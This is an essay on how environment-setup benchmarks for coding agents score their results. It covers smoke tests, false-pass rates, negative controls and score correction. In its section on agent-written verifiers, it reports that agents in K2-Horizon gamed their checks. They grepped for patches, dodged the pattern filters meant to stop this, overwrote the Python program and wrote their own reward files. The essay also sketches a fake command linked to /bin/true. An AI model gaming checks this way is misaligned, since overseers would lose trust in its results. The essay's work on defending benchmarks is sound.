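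A better argument for lighter checks is that they make it possible to include more projects. Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) give this reason for also choosing checks lighter than a test suite in *EnvBench*, a setup benchmark of 994 repositories. They expected the checks to find most setup problems except those that appear only when the code runs. Huang and colleagues criticise EnvBench for missing these runtime problems, including its use of compilation checks for Java, although their own build checks have the same gap to some extent.

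Java may be the exception, because by default `mvn clean install` and `gradle clean build` run the project's unit tests after compiling and stop with an error if one fails. Rust's `cargo build` only compiles. If Huang and colleagues ran the commands as they give them, a single failing test would make a Java project count as a failed setup, but failing tests would not affect the result for a Rust project. That may explain much of the 57-point gap between the two languages.

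### Why RAT's score rises as repositories offer less

Huang and colleagues describe S1 to S3 as increasingly difficult because the agent has less information about the environment at each step. RAT's score still rises by 41.5 points from S1 to S3. They write that the S3 result indicates RAT may find entry points and generate effective smoke tests by itself.

That could explain how RAT copes without a test suite, but not why it would do better without one. An agent has to install the same libraries however well it chooses its tests, and a missing suite doesn't make that easier. The simplest explanation is that the S3 tests require less of the environment.

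The length of the runs is consistent with this. According to the project page, *RAT / RunAnyThing*, an average S3 repository took 14.4 minutes and about 122,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), while an average S2 repository took 59.4 minutes and about 455,000 tokens. RAT stops when its tests pass, so tests that pass easily would produce short sessions, but so would simpler projects.

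In the formula for the reported score, *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*, several quite different combinations give 92%:

| False pass rate *f* | True success rate *s* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 74% | 69% |

In the last row, RAT is no better at setting up S3 repositories than S2 repositories, and the whole increase comes from the test.

Repo2Run's 3.0% looks like good evidence against such a loose test. If half of all broken environments passed the S3 tests, Repo2Run should have scored at least 50%, however bad its setups were. It scored 3.0%, so *f* was at most 3% for the environments it built. RAT's score would then be almost entirely genuine.

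This argument holds only if the tests ran in Repo2Run's containers, and there is some reason to doubt that they usually did. One of the generator's fallback checks depends only on the repository's folder structure, so it passes in any container with a copy of the repository, even if nothing is installed. If even a tenth of the S3 tests were of this kind, Repo2Run should have scored about 10%. Pan and colleagues describe Repo2Run as an agent that repairs installation and test failures, then writes the successful commands into a Dockerfile. In a repository without tests, pytest returns an error every time because there is nothing to run. Repo2Run may therefore have used up its steps on an error it couldn't fix and never produced an environment to test. In that case the 3.0% would reflect that Repo2Run was not designed for such repositories, and would not limit *f*.

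Scores for a simpler method would help to settle this, but the scenario table covers only RAT and Repo2Run. pipreqs, a program that lists the libraries a Python project needs by reading its import statements, gets 35.8% on RATBench's Python repositories overall. If it got 80% on S3, the tests would clearly be easy. An untouched container, with nothing installed, would be even more informative as a negative control, because a sound test has to fail there.

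The repositories probably differ between scenarios too. Developers often write a Dockerfile because their program needs a database or some other service, so S1 probably contains more of these projects. A repository with neither tests nor setup scripts is more likely to be a small tool or a research script. RAT does badly on large projects, so a modest difference in size between the scenarios could shift its score by several points. Huang and colleagues could have avoided this by using the same repositories three times, first complete, then without their container files, and then without their tests as well.

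RAT's design also gives it an advantage. Its tool `construct_test` looks for entry points and run commands, which RATBench also uses to score S3. RAT can therefore keep working on an environment until the environment passes the kind of check that RATBench will apply, while Repo2Run has no such tool. RAT would have this advantage even if the S3 tests did not come from its own sessions.

When RAT loses its special tools and has to rely on basic shell commands, its overall Python score drops from 63.2% to 55.7%. But this experiment removes all the special tools at once, including web search, and the paper doesn't break down the result by scenario. Isolating the effect of `construct_test` would require removing only that tool, or giving it to Repo2Run, and then repeating S3.

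### Results on other repositories

Huang and colleagues also ran RAT on the 420 Python repositories in Repo2Run's benchmark, to address the concern that their own dataset might favour it. RAT scored 36%, well below its score on RATBench, so these repositories are either harder for RAT or scored more strictly. They report no other agent's score, so we can't tell whether RAT is still ahead on this benchmark.

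Pan and colleagues give a better idea of the ranking. They compared their agent, Graph2Env, with RAT and five other methods on 200 Python repositories from RATBench and EnvBench. Graph2Env reached an ESSR of 59.3%, and the other six reached at most 50.3%. On a second measure, the rate of successful environment builds, Claude Code reached 71.5%, while the earlier specialised setup agents, including RAT, reached at most 52.5%. Huang and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in a test on 30 Python repositories, where RAT's ESSR was 76.7% and Claude Code's was 33.2%.

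Several things could explain the reversal. The measures differ, Claude Code may have used a newer model in the later study, and Pan and colleagues favoured difficult repositories, which a screening agent could not set up within ten steps. The sample is also small, at 30 repositories, and most of them score either 0% or 100%, so the margin of error on 76.7% is about 15 points either way.

Both outside comparisons score environments by the repositories' own tests. They are useful for judging RAT as a setup agent, but neither repeats S3.

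### The overall score doesn't match the scenario scores

Huang and colleagues also report an overall Python score for each agent, 63.2% for RAT and 44.8% for Repo2Run. Repo2Run's overall score is higher than its best score in the three scenarios, 39.8%. A weighted average can't be higher than its largest component, so the two tables can't describe the same repositories scored in the same way.

The overall result is clearly not a simple mixture of the three scenario runs, and RAT's own figures add to the evidence. RAT averaged 24.3 minutes and 421,900 tokens per repository overall. A mixture would need at least 64% of its repositories from S3 to get the time that low, but at most 10% from S3 to get the token count that high. This evidence is weaker than Repo2Run's scores because running times depend on the machine and on how quickly the model's provider responds.

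The overall score of 63.2% isn't quite consistent with the core set of 500 Python projects either. Weighting RAT's results for small, medium and large projects by their shares in that set gives 58%. A score of 63.2% would require large projects to make up less than 2% of the sample, but they make up over 10% of the core set.

The overall scores seem more likely to be based on around 150 repositories than on 30, which would give a margin of error of about eight points. Both scores also appear in a comparison of language models, in which Huang and colleagues tested weaker models on 150 Python repositories and stronger ones on only 30, to save money. They mention DeepSeek-V3 among the stronger models, which would mean that the overall scores are based on 30 repositories. But they also report a correlation of −0.29 between the depth of a project's folders and RAT's score, with a *p*-value of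 0.0009, and a correlation of that size gives that *p*-value only with about 130 repositories.

The project page covers an earlier version of the benchmark with four languages. It already has the overall scores and RAT's three scenario scores, but no scenario scores for Repo2Run. Huang and colleagues may have run Repo2Run on the scenarios later, with other repositories or settings, which could explain the mismatch.

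The overall scores may instead come from repositories in the core set, which all have tests and a Dockerfile, with the Dockerfile hidden from the agent. RAT's instructions suggest this possibility because, in standard mode, they state that the repository never had a Dockerfile or that someone has removed it. The public code also has an option, `--use-dockerfile`, to build the container from the repository's own Dockerfile. Hiding the Dockerfile would create a fourth setting, different from S1, where the agent can use it, and from S2, where the repository never had one. This is only a guess, but it would allow an overall score above all three scenario scores.

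RAT's lead over Repo2Run depends heavily on the choice of table. It is 18.4 points in the overall results but 48 points in the scenario table (70.7% against 22.7%), where Huang and colleagues average the three scenarios with equal weight. Without S3, the only scenario that uses generated tests, the averages would be 60.0% and 32.6%, a lead of 27.4 points. S3 supplies about 62% of RAT's total lead in that table. S1 and S2 are probably a better basis for comparing the two agents as setup tools, because they at least use tests that the developers wrote.

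### What happened when the researchers deleted the tests

To make sure that their generated tests were not "trivially passing", Huang and colleagues deleted the test files from repositories that had some and checked whether their method could still find a way to run the program. It identified a valid entry point in 70% of the cases. They conclude that the method is effective for smoke testing.

The 70% measures how often the method finds something to run, which matters because a generator that rarely found an entry point would be of little use to an evaluator. It doesn't measure how often the resulting tests pass trivially. That depends on what happens when a test runs in a bad environment, and deleting test files doesn't make the environment any worse, because the program and its libraries are unaffected.

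tempconv shows the difference. If somebody deleted its tests (supposing that it had any) and the method then proposed `tempconv --help`, the experiment would count a success, because `tempconv` is the correct entry point. Yet that command passes even when pandas is missing. To find out whether the test can detect this, the researchers would have had to remove pandas and run the test again.

The deleted suites could also have served as a hidden standard. Running the generated test and the original suite in the same set of containers, some good and some bad, and counting how often they disagree would have given an estimate of *f*, which is missing from the S3 result.

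Even the 70% rate for finding entry points may be too high for repositories that never had tests. Projects with tests tend to be more popular and are probably better documented, so their entry points should be easier to find. Deleting the test files may also leave behind traces that a project without tests may lack, such as a CI configuration that installs the program and runs it. Huang and colleagues don't report how many repositories they used, or what made an entry point "valid".

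In the other 30% of cases, the method would presumably use its fallback checks. If S3 had the same proportions and all of these weak checks passed, they would supply 30 of RAT's 92 points, and RAT would have passed about 89% of the tests that used a real entry point. That is still a high score, but nobody has shown that those tests fail when they should.

Huang and colleagues claim only that the tests verify "basic executability" and provide a first layer of checking for repositories that had none. This is reasonable, since even a help command can expose a wrong Python version, as it probably did for ALEAPP. But the 70.7% average in the scenario table goes beyond that claim, because it gives a developer's full test suite the same weight as a basic check that a program starts.

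## Checking that a generated test can fail

To find out whether a test passes trivially, an evaluator has to run it on a negative control. For a setup test, the control is either the untouched container or one the evaluator has broken on purpose. If the test passes there, its result gives no information about the agent's work. Huang and colleagues used no such control in their experiment of deleting test files.

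### Breaking tempconv on purpose

The invented project tempconv needs only three broken versions to separate its four smoke tests. In the first, the container holds Python and the source code, but nobody has run `pip install`. In the second, someone has installed tempconv but not pandas. In the third, everything is installed, but the evaluator has replaced the conversion function with an empty stub, a function that does nothing:

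```python
def convert(path):
    pass
```

| Test | Working setup | Nothing installed | No pandas | Empty stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: the expected files exist | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| T2: `python -c "import tempconv"` | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| T3: `tempconv --help` | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| T4: `tempconv sample.csv` | pass | fail | fail | pass |

T2 passes with nothing installed because it finds the source code in the current folder. The same command fails with `No module named 'tempconv'` when run from any other folder. Running T2 from another folder therefore makes it test installation, although it still passes without pandas.

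An evaluator of setup agents should drop T1 and T2 as written, since both pass before the agent has done anything. T3 is not trivial, but T4 fails in every container where T3 fails and in one more, so T3 adds nothing to the verdict when T4 is available. Keeping T3 alongside T4 can do harm, because HerAgent's and RATBench's scoring rules would both give credit for passing it. T3 is still useful as a fallback for projects with no documented command like T4.

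T4 can stay in a benchmark of environment setup despite the empty stub, because the agent's job was to install tempconv, not to write it. If the job had been to write `convert`, we couldn't tell from T4 whether the agent had written anything.

The table should also include the working setup, because a test that fails there, as `pytest` does on tempconv, is as useless as one that always passes. A setup benchmark should therefore keep a test only if it passes in a working environment and fails in the untouched container. Among those tests, it should prefer the ones that fail in the largest number of partly broken environments.

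Controls can also go wrong. `pip install .` copies the package, and the `tempconv` command runs the copy. An evaluator who edits `cli.py` in the repository and forgets to reinstall will test the intact program, and may then reject a good test for failing to detect the stub. Evaluators can avoid this by confirming by hand that each control is broken.

### Mutation testing

Controls made by hand cover only the faults the evaluator thought of. Mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, produces controls in bulk. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant has "killed" it. The share of mutants killed measures how much the tests can detect.

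On tempconv, one mutant might change `9 / 5` to `5 / 9`, and another `+ 32` to `- 32`. T4 passes on both because the program prints wrong temperatures without an error. A mutant that misspells the column name `"celsius"` makes the program crash, so T4 kills it. A smoke test kills few mutants other than those that crash on the path it runs.

For environment setup, the evaluator mutates the environment. The evaluator starts from a working container, makes one copy for each library, removes that library from its copy and runs the smoke test again. This requires no test suite and adds little work beyond running the test a few dozen times. On tempconv, where pandas is the only library, T4 would kill the one mutant and T3 would not.

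Some evidence from outside environment setup suggests that these partial failures matter more than the untouched container. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, which are scripts whose exit code determines whether a benchmark accepts an agent's work. It checks the official verifiers of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent serves airline and bank customers. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a correct solution with one step removed. On average, those 33 verifiers caught only 53% of the near-misses. T3 has the same weakness, since it fails with nothing installed but passes with one library missing.

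A surviving mutant doesn't always mean that the test is weak. If the program never uses a library, the environment still works without it, and the test should pass. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. Zhang and colleagues damaged reference solutions from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by cutting them short or corrupting them. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged versions, but on inspection 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, so they were equivalent mutants. Treating all 44 as false passes would have overstated the false-pass count more than fourfold.

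### Comparing a smoke test with a hidden suite

Negative controls show whether a test can fail, but not how often it fails on the broken setups that agents actually leave behind, and that rate determines the error in a benchmark's score. To measure it, the evaluator can have several agents set up the same repositories, run both the generated smoke test and the hidden suite in every container, and use the suite's results to determine which setups are good. Huang and colleagues could have made this comparison using their deleted suites.

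The earlier formula for the reported score used *s* for the agent's true success rate and assumed that every working setup passes. Without that assumption there are three quantities, and from here on the letters are:

- *t*, the agent's true success rate
- *s*, the share of good setups that pass the smoke test
- *f*, the share of bad setups that pass it (the false pass rate)

Good setups contribute *s* × *t* to the reported score and bad ones contribute *f* × (1 − *t*), so the score is

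*s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*.

Suppose that the suite finds 60 good setups and 40 bad ones, and that the smoke test gives these results (the figures are invented):

| | Smoke test passes | Smoke test fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good setups | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Bad setups | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

Here *s* is 95% and *f* is 60%. The benchmark reports a success rate of 81% when the true rate is 60%, and only 57 of the 81 passes (70%) are correct. The smoke test agrees with the suite on 73 of the 100 setups, compared with 60 for a command that always returns zero.

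The reliability of a pass also depends on how often the agent truly succeeds. With the same *s* and *f*, 93% of passes are correct for an agent that truly succeeds on 90% of repositories, compared with 40% for an agent that succeeds on 30%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for language models that grade answers. They also show that the reported score is too high when *t* is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when it is above. In the invented example that threshold is 92%, so the smoke test would overstate nearly every agent's score.

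The set of containers used for this comparison needs checking too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that its test cases would expose three useless verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. It also applies mutation testing in reverse, changing one check in a verifier at a time and requiring that the verdict on at least one case changes. The equivalent for smoke tests is to include plenty of bad setups in the comparison. If a strong agent built all the containers and 95% of them work, a test that always passes will agree with the suite 95% of the time.

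A hidden suite can also pass trivially. Yin and colleagues discarded all 37 of their Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. This matters a lot for environment setup because developers often tell a test to skip itself when an optional library is missing, and pytest exits with code zero even if it skips every test. An evaluator should record how many tests ran and compare that number with the number in a working environment.

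### What the errors do to a ranking

If two agents have the same *s* and the same *f*, the smoke test ranks them correctly but multiplies the gap between them by *s* − *f*, which is 0.35 in the example. Agents that truly succeed on 80% and 40% of repositories would score 88% and 74%, so the 40-point gap shrinks to 14 points. To distinguish them with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about six times as many repositories.

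Statisticians call *s* − *f* Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test whose result is unrelated to the truth.

The ranking can reverse when *f* differs between agents. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of repositories and usually fails completely, with nothing installed, so only 20% of its broken setups pass. Agent B succeeds on 50% but usually fails by missing a single library, so 60% of its broken setups pass. If *s* is 95% for both, A scores 65% and B scores 77.5%.

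Such a difference is likely when one of the agents uses smoke tests itself. If that agent stops as soon as `tempconv --help` succeeds, its remaining failures are the ones this command misses. If the benchmark then scores it with the same kind of check, both its *f* and its score approach 100%, whatever its true success rate.

This also weakens the argument from Repo2Run's 3% score on repositories without tests. Even if the tests had run in all of its containers, a low *f* for Repo2Run would be weak evidence about *f* for RAT, which generates smoke tests itself.

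Fiedler (2026) reports a real reversal of this kind in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Other models judged two language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores using error rates measured on one of them, a comparison of the two came out confidently negative, although the true difference was positive.

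### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can solve the formula for the true success rate:

*t* = (reported score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, (0.81 − 0.60) / 0.35 gives back 60%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is when the screening test makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it as the classic estimate for this problem.

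The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty, often severely. Let *p* be the reported score on *n* new repositories, and suppose that the evaluator measured *f* on *m*₀ bad setups and *s* on *m*₁ good ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* − *f*)².

Dividing by (*s* − *f*)² widens the margin of error when *s* and *f* are close. Suppose the evaluator takes *s* and *f* from the 100 setups above, then runs smoke tests on 200 repositories without suites, where an agent scores 81%. The corrected rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of about 25 points either way. Even with unlimited new repositories, the margin would be about 20 points, because *s* and *f* would remain uncertain. Improving the smoke test helps more than improving the correction. If the test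 had a false pass rate of 20% instead of 60%, the margin with 200 repositories would be about 12 points.

Nearly half the variance in the first calculation comes from having only 40 bad setups. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind, then collecting more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. For smoke tests, that will usually mean looking for more failures.

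Studies that apply the correction to language-model judges show that it can give impossible or very uncertain results when there is little data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a film catalogue rested on three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In the invented example, any agent that scored under 60% would also get a negative corrected score, with a reported 55% becoming −14%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which makes them presentable but no more accurate. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two experimental conditions separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The researchers concluded that they could not use the corrected difference as a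 headline result.

The evaluator has to measure *s* and *f* on repositories that have test suites, then apply those values to repositories that don't. Lee and colleagues show that the correction tolerates a different mix of good and bad cases, provided the error rates stay the same. The error rates probably differ here, because projects without tests are likely to receive weaker smoke tests, with a higher *f*. If the evaluator underestimates *f*, even the corrected estimate of the agent's success will be too high.

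A partial remedy is to measure error rates separately for each kind of test. If documented commands and help pages have different false pass rates, the evaluator can apply each rate to the repositories that received that kind of test. Fiedler's results suggest measuring error rates separately for each agent too, at least until there is evidence that the rates agree. In one of Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates between models that differed too much made the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. These measurements require many labelled setups, and for many benchmarks discarding the weakest tests would take less work.

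### Verifiers that agents write

Some companies now use agents to produce coding tasks for training other agents, and each task needs a verifier. Their pipelines run a negative control on every verifier, so they are the best source of evidence on what such a control catches.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 807,693 tasks from GitHub pull requests. It kept only pull requests that included tests, and used a language model to separate the test changes from the fix. An agent then built a container and wrote a script, `evaluation.sh`, which ran the developers' tests or, if these had no simple way to start, new tests that the agent wrote. Two tools let the agent switch the repository between its buggy and fixed states. The pipeline accepted a script only if it returned an error on the buggy code and zero on the fixed code. If the script failed this check, the agent saw what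 went wrong and tried again, within a limit such as 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

That increase measures how often the agent ended up with an accepted script, which doesn't show that the scripts were good. A script can meet the condition without running the code it is meant to test. In one case, the fix changed a Scala program, and the agent's script used `grep`, a text search command, to look for the new lines in the source file. This script, a more elaborate form of T1, fails before the fix and passes after it, but it would also pass if the program no longer compiled.

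Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore have a language model read each script during the loop and reject any that only match text. The effect is visible in their comparison of models on 320 pull requests:

| Model | Fails before the fix, passes after | Also runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 82.5% | 78.4% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, about one in twelve of the scripts that satisfied the two-state check relied on text matching. The order of these three models also reverses completely, as happens when false pass rates differ between agents. The new order is weak evidence of which model is better, though, because Qwen-Next-80A3 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only two pull requests and is the researchers' own model, trained on scripts that had passed this filter.

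*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports the same shortcut. Its agents also build a container and a verifier from each pull request, and the verifier must fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. In the first runs, the agents often avoided running a real test suite. A script that always returned zero would have passed on the original code and been rejected, so the agents found easy ways to detect the fix itself. Some scripts only checked that the patch files existed, others searched the text of the reference patch, and others used `git diff`, which lists changes to the code.

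The team first added pattern checks for these tricks, but the agents got around them with inline scripts and custom commands. The team then added a language model that reads the verifier and a record of its execution. The model checks that the script starts a recognised test program, that the result comes from real comparisons, and that the result differs between the original and the fixed code. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team rated 38,000 of them high quality.

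Another part of K2-Horizon turns science problems into tasks. The team tests each verifier with empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers, all of which must score zero. They found that the largest class of exploits came from the container rather than the tasks. The agent had full control of the system in which the verifier later ran, so it could replace the Python program or write the file containing its own reward. The team then took these privileges away from the agent and made the verifier stop any processes the agent had left running, and the exploits did not appear in later audits.

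A benchmark of environment setup can't copy this fix directly, because installing system software usually requires full control of the container. An agent could create a command named `tempconv` that is only a link to `/bin/true`, which always succeeds. T3 and T4 would then both pass with nothing else installed. There is no sign that RAT or any other setup agent has done this, but rewarding agents for passing these tests during training would encourage it. An evaluator can add the fake command as a fourth negative control.

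### Measured error rates

VerifierBench measures how good generated verifiers are. An agent receives a task's instructions and environment and writes a verifier. Yin and colleagues run it on hidden solutions already known to be valid or invalid. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 solutions, including valid alternatives to the reference solution, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. Across 19 models, the verifiers accept 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and reject 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones.

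In the notation used here, *s* is at most 70% and *f* is at most 21%. (A verifier that crashes counts as wrong on both kinds of solution, so the true *f* may be lower.) The main score in VerifierBench is 100 times Youden's J, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reaches 62. The results for the 47 code tasks, all bug fixes in Python projects, vary much more:

| Model | Valid fixes accepted | Invalid fixes rejected | J |
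|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.0% | 81.4% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% | −0.06 |

GPT-5.1's verifiers reject nearly all the bad fixes, but they also reject every good one. An evaluator who ran only negative controls would think they were excellent. This pattern is common. In the nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of wrong rejections came from verifiers that reject every solution to their task.

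Running each verifier once on a solution known to be correct would expose these faults, but the agents often never managed to. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers. For eight, the agent had not seen any correct solution pass before it finished. For the other eight, the agent had tried a correct solution, but only one that happened to satisfy an unnecessary condition in the verifier. One verifier for a bug in the web framework Django rejected any fix that changed a file called `__init__.py`. The agent's trial fix was in a different file, so it passed, but all four hidden correct fixes failed.

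Veritas tries to prevent such errors by giving the agent better instructions and a trial run. After the agent writes a verifier, the system runs it. On some benchmarks, it runs the verifier against a state known to be wrong, such as the task's untouched starting point. If the verifier crashes or accepts the wrong state, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes its own trial. Otherwise the system delivers the original, so a verifier that accepted a wrong state can still end up in use. That may be acceptable in a study of how well agents write verifiers, but a benchmark should drop the task.

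On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, Veritas's verifiers reject 97% of the untouched starting states and 89% of the damaged solutions that the official tests also reject. They accept only 45% of the reference solutions. Seven ordinary coding agents using the same language model accept between 30% and 42% of the reference solutions and reject between 64% and 94% of the untouched states. These figures, too, count a missing verdict as an error.

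Generated verifiers are mostly too strict because they try to establish that a result is correct, and an agent that has to guess at the requirements will often add unnecessary ones. A smoke test requires very little, so it is likely to be too lenient. The error rates in VerifierBench and Veritas therefore can't be used in place of the missing *f* of a smoke test.

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases comes close to a smoke test. The task is to write a function that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the starting files include a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, wrote a verifier that checks only whether the function returns a point on the plate in reasonable time. The placeholder passes this check, much as T4 passes with the empty stub. Veritas's verifier alters the signals to imitate damage at three points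 and requires an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder fails at the first point.

### When there is no fixed version to compare with

A pull request supplies code from before and after a fix, so a pipeline can check that a verifier fails on the old code and passes on the new. A repository without tests doesn't come with such a pair. For environment setup, however, the evaluator always has the failing state, which is the container before the agent changes it. Running every generated test there takes very little compute and removes tests like T1 and T2. It would also have caught any folder-structure checks among RATBench's smoke tests.

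Showing that the test can pass is harder, because somebody has to produce a working environment, perhaps from a container that the developers publish or by letting a strong agent try several times. If the test fails on every attempt, the evaluator can't tell whether the repository is difficult or the test is bad. The K2-Horizon team advise treating a task that no agent solves as a possible fault in the task. In their science problems, the most common cause of such false failures was a mistake shared by the verifier and the reference solution, which made the verifier reject every correct answer. For a smoke test, more likely causes would be a missing password or a file that the repository doesn't include.

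An evaluator can also vary the input instead of the environment. `tempconv sample.csv` should return zero, and `tempconv missing.csv`, where the file doesn't exist, should return an error. The empty stub and a link to `/bin/true` return zero for both commands, so requiring both results catches two faults that T4 alone misses. Neither command requires a test suite or any knowledge of the correct temperatures. For a stronger check, the evaluator could write a file containing 100 °C and look for 212 in the output, as Veritas's verifier does with its artificial damage. This requires some understanding of what the program is for, which a language model can often get from the README.

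Removing libraries one at a time also works without a suite, but it can miss a library that was never installed, because it starts from an environment that the evaluator believes to be complete. If the only test is T3 and the agent never installed pandas, the environment passes, and there is no pandas to remove. Rerunning the help command won't reveal the gap, though a program could find the line `import pandas as pd` by reading the source code.

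## Import checks compared with running the code

A Python file uses an import statement, such as `import pandas` in tempconv, to load code from another file or a library. RAT falls back on checking imports when a project has nothing better to run, and *EnvBench* scores all its Python projects with an import check.

A static import check reads the source code and looks for a file that matches each imported name, without running anything. A runtime import check makes Python carry out the import, which executes the imported file from top to bottom. Both take little compute, and neither needs a test suite or a documented command. Each catches some faults that the other misses.

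### What each kind of check misses

EnvBench's static tool is Pyright, a type checker from Microsoft. In the tempconv container without pandas, Pyright reads all of `cli.py` without running it and reports that it can't find pandas, which is imported in the body of `convert`. The runtime check `python -c "import tempconv.cli"` passes there because Python defines `convert` without executing its body.

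Other faults reverse this result:

| State of the environment | Pyright's missing-import count | Runtime import |
|---|---|---|
| A library imported at the top of a file is missing | usually detects it | detects it |
| A library imported inside a function is missing | usually detects it | misses it |
| A library is installed, but a system library it needs is missing | misses it | detects it if the import loads that part |
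| Two installed libraries have incompatible compiled code | misses it | detects it if the import loads that part |
| The installed version lacks a function that the code imports | misses it | detects it |
| The project itself is not installed | usually misses it | misses it in the project's root folder |
| An optional library is absent, and the program works without it | reports an error | passes |

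Many Python libraries contain parts compiled from C or a similar language, and these can fail to load even when Pyright finds the library's files and reports no problem. OpenCV, an image-processing library, often fails to import in a minimal container because a system graphics library is missing. A library compiled for version 1 of NumPy, the standard package for numerical arrays, can fail to load alongside version 2. Importing the library at runtime exposes both faults, unless the compiled part loads only when it is first used.

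An installed library can also be the wrong version. *Conflict-aware Inference of Python Compatible Runtime Environments with Domain Knowledge Graph* (Cheng, Zhu and Hu, 2022) describes a script that imports `InfluxDBClusterClient` from the database library `influxdb`. The latest version at the time, 5.3.1, no longer contained that name, so Python raised an import error. Pyright's missing-import rule would not catch this error, because it covers only missing modules and `influxdb` was installed.

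Cheng and colleagues also tried to install every available version of more than 10,000 popular packages, then imported each module in the versions that installed. The failure rate for these imports was about 21% in both Python 2 and Python 3, with causes such as missing dependencies or an incompatible Python version. A static check that only looks for each module's file would miss nearly all of these failures. The share of projects affected is probably much lower than 21%, since many of these modules must belong to optional features that few programs load.

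Pyright can accept a library that isn't installed. According to its *Import Resolution* documentation, it searches the project's own folders, then the installed packages, and then a bundled collection of stubs, which are files that describe a library's functions without containing their code. When pyright finds a stub but no source, it reports `reportMissingModuleSource` rather than `reportMissingImports`, and EnvBench counts only the latter. Pyright bundles a stub for PyYAML, so a project that needs only PyYAML would pass EnvBench's import check even if nothing had been installed in the container.

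Searching the project first also causes problems in runtime checks. T2 passed with nothing installed because Python found the `tempconv` folder in the current directory. Pyright also looks in `src`, where many projects keep their code but Python doesn't look by default. An uninstalled project with that layout fails the runtime import but passes the static check.

An import check can also pass when a library is missing if the repository has a folder with the same name. Many repositories keep their Dockerfiles in a folder called `docker`, and Docker's Python library is imported as `docker`. If the library is missing, `import docker` still succeeds from the root folder because Python treats the `docker` folder as an empty package. The program fails only when it tries to use something from the library. Running the import from an empty folder avoids this false pass.

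Static checks also raise false alarms. If a program tries to import a faster library and uses a slower one when the first is absent, the runtime import passes, but pyright can still report the absent library. Pyright also can't follow imports that require running code, such as an import whose module name the program builds from text. Editable installs, which make Python load a project from its source folder instead of a copy, are a common case. The packaging tool setuptools sets them up with executable code by default, so pyright may fail to find a package that Python can import.

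### EnvBench's case for a cheap check

EnvBench contains 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin. The setup agent, or a single call to a language model, must produce a shell script, which EnvBench runs in a container. A Python setup succeeds if the script returns zero and pyright then reports no missing imports anywhere in the codebase. For Java and Kotlin projects, the evaluation program runs `gradle build` or `mvn compile`.

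Compilation is a stronger check than pyright's import count because it catches many wrong versions that the count misses. Gradle's `build` normally runs the project's tests, but Maven's `compile` doesn't, so the 397 Gradle projects faced a stricter check than the 268 Maven projects unless the evaluators turned the tests off.

Eliseeva and colleagues wanted lighter checks in order to increase scale, and the gain is large. The two earlier setup benchmarks discussed in *EnvBench* had 40 and 50 repositories, and one relied on manual inspection to decide whether a build or test run had succeeded. EnvBench also accepts projects with as few as ten stars, while the earlier two required at least 1,000 and 100. Its checks return an error count as well as a verdict, which allows partial credit on projects that nobody could set up perfectly. The same checks could be used to train agents, and a later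 version of the benchmark could add test suites as agents improve.

They also point out that the benchmark remains hard for strong models. This is a weaker argument, because a check that wrongly rejects good environments also makes a benchmark hard.

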